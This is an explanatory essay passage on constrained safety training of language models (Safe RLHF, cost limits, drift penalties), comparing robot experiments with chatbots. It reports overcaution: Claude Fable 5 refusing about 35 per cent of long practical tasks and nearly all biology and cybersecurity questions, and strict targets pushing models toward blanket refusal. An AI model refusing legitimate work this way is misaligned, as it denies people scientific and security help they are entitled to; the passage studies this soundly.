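Caution has caused more problems where a rejected answer has no easy substitute. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent risky-looking requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. The company told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific and security work would be affected. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The system card's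 over-refusal rate of 0.01 per cent for Fable 5 does not reflect these refusals, because Anthropic measured it without the extra safeguards.

Developers can limit the drawbacks of strictness by applying it only to some users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### How the settings differ

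The four explanations for the benefits of strictness come mainly from robot experiments, and language model training differs from those in several ways.

| | Robot tasks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One case | An episode of up to 1,000 steps | Usually a single response |
| Source of the cost | Rules in a simulator | A network's prediction of human judgement |
| Lowest possible cost | 0 | No fixed minimum in Safe RLHF |
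| What varies between cases | Starting positions, layouts and chance | Prompts, some harmless and some harmful |
| Starting policy | Usually untrained | Already fluent, and able to answer or refuse |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting policy | Usually none | Standard |

No experiment has tested the explanations against each other on language models, so any claim below that an explanation should carry over is an inference from these differences.

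### Oscillation: possible, but probably a small factor

The drift penalty removes one source of instability. LARA's theory shows that, for a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by

exp((reward − λ · cost)/β)

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. As λ rises, the mean cost of this policy falls smoothly, at a rate equal to the variance of cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. With a variance of 1 and β at 0.1, for example, raising λ by 0.01 lowers mean cost by about 0.1. Without the penalty, the best policy can jump from a dangerous option to a safe one as λ crosses a single value, and then jump back.

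A smooth response does not prevent overshoot, because the model still takes time to adapt to each new λ. Safe RLHF's update rule could even lengthen the delay:

λ ← λ · exp(α · λ · (mean cost − limit))

The smaller λ is, the more slowly it changes. With the researchers' first-round settings (α = 0.01, λ starting at 1 and a limit of 0), λ falls to about 0.08 if mean cost stays at −12 for 100 updates. If mean cost then rises to 3, λ needs about 400 updates to return to 1, whereas the ordinary additive rule would need about 30. A model could therefore spend a long time over the limit with almost no penalty.

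A stricter target would help if a model were swinging around its limit when training stopped, but there is little sign that this happens. The first-round Safe RLHF model ended more than 12 units below its limit.

### Measurement error: less noise, more bias

Responses are short and take little compute to sample, so random error is much less of a problem than for robots. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average over 4,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.16. But larger samples don't reduce errors in the cost model or differences between the training prompts and those that users send.

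Suppose responses to harmless prompts have a cost of −10 and responses to harmful prompts have a cost of 4. With equal numbers of each, the mean cost is −3, which is within a limit of 0. If 80 per cent of the test prompts are harmful, the mean rises to 1.2 and the model fails. Suppose the model is instead trained against a limit of −3.75. If it met that limit by lowering the cost on harmful prompts to 2.5, the test mean would be 0 and it would just pass. But it could also meet the limit by lowering the cost on harmless prompts to −11.5, and the test mean would then be 0.9, still over the limit.

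Conversations can also be longer than those used in training. Safe RLHF trained only on single exchanges. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without added instructions gave a harmless response to 99.3 per cent of risky single prompts, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60 per cent of longer conversations. The two tests use different grading standards, so conversation length doesn't explain the whole gap.

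The reason for a margin therefore carries over, but a margin measured in the learned score protects poorly against errors in that score. A stricter target may make those errors larger.

### The learning signal: the best fit

Cancellation should be worse in language models than in robots. Under a budget of 25, an episode with no violations can offset at most 25 units of excess cost elsewhere, but Safe RLHF's costs have no lower bound, so the offset has no such limit. Many of its training prompts also have nothing to do with safety, and easy, safe responses to those can offset harmful ones without the model learning anything about caution. In the example above, responses to the harmful prompts could have an average cost of 10 before the overall mean reached the limit.

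A target that applies to each response removes this problem, and RePO's results are what one would expect if cancellation mattered. Such a target may also reduce helpfulness less in a language model than in a robot. A language model sees the prompt before it responds, so it can be careful with risky prompts and helpful with the rest. The agent in the guarded maze could not see whether the guard was there, so it had to avoid the short route every time. Dual-use requests are the exception, because the model cannot see the user's intent. Safe-completion training also improved safety most clearly on these prompts in the controlled comparison.

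The other half of this explanation, the escape from local optima, is harder to apply. In LARA's theory the drift penalty leaves a single best policy, but the theory covers every possible policy, and a neural network may still get stuck in a local optimum. The drift penalty also discourages large changes, which are needed to meet a target like that of Chittepu and colleagues, where RAD's costs must improve on the starting model's. A strict target might push a model out of a mediocre solution or into blanket refusal.

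### Exploration: mostly absent

An untrained robot has to discover safe behaviour by accident, but a language model can usually produce some before safety training. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful and harmless responses in almost equal numbers, and they sampled two responses to each prompt with increased randomness. Training therefore had plenty of examples of both kinds from the first batch and did not need a stricter target to produce them.

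Some useful behaviour may still be rare. If a starting model gives a careful partial answer only once in 1,000 responses, a batch of 128 has a 12 per cent chance of containing one, while refusals may appear in every batch. A strict target would then mostly reinforce refusals, and the drift penalty would also favour them because the starting model already gives them often. Exploration may therefore explain over-refusal better than it explains any benefit of strictness. OpenAI's method avoids this problem by showing the model examples of partial answers before reinforcement learning.
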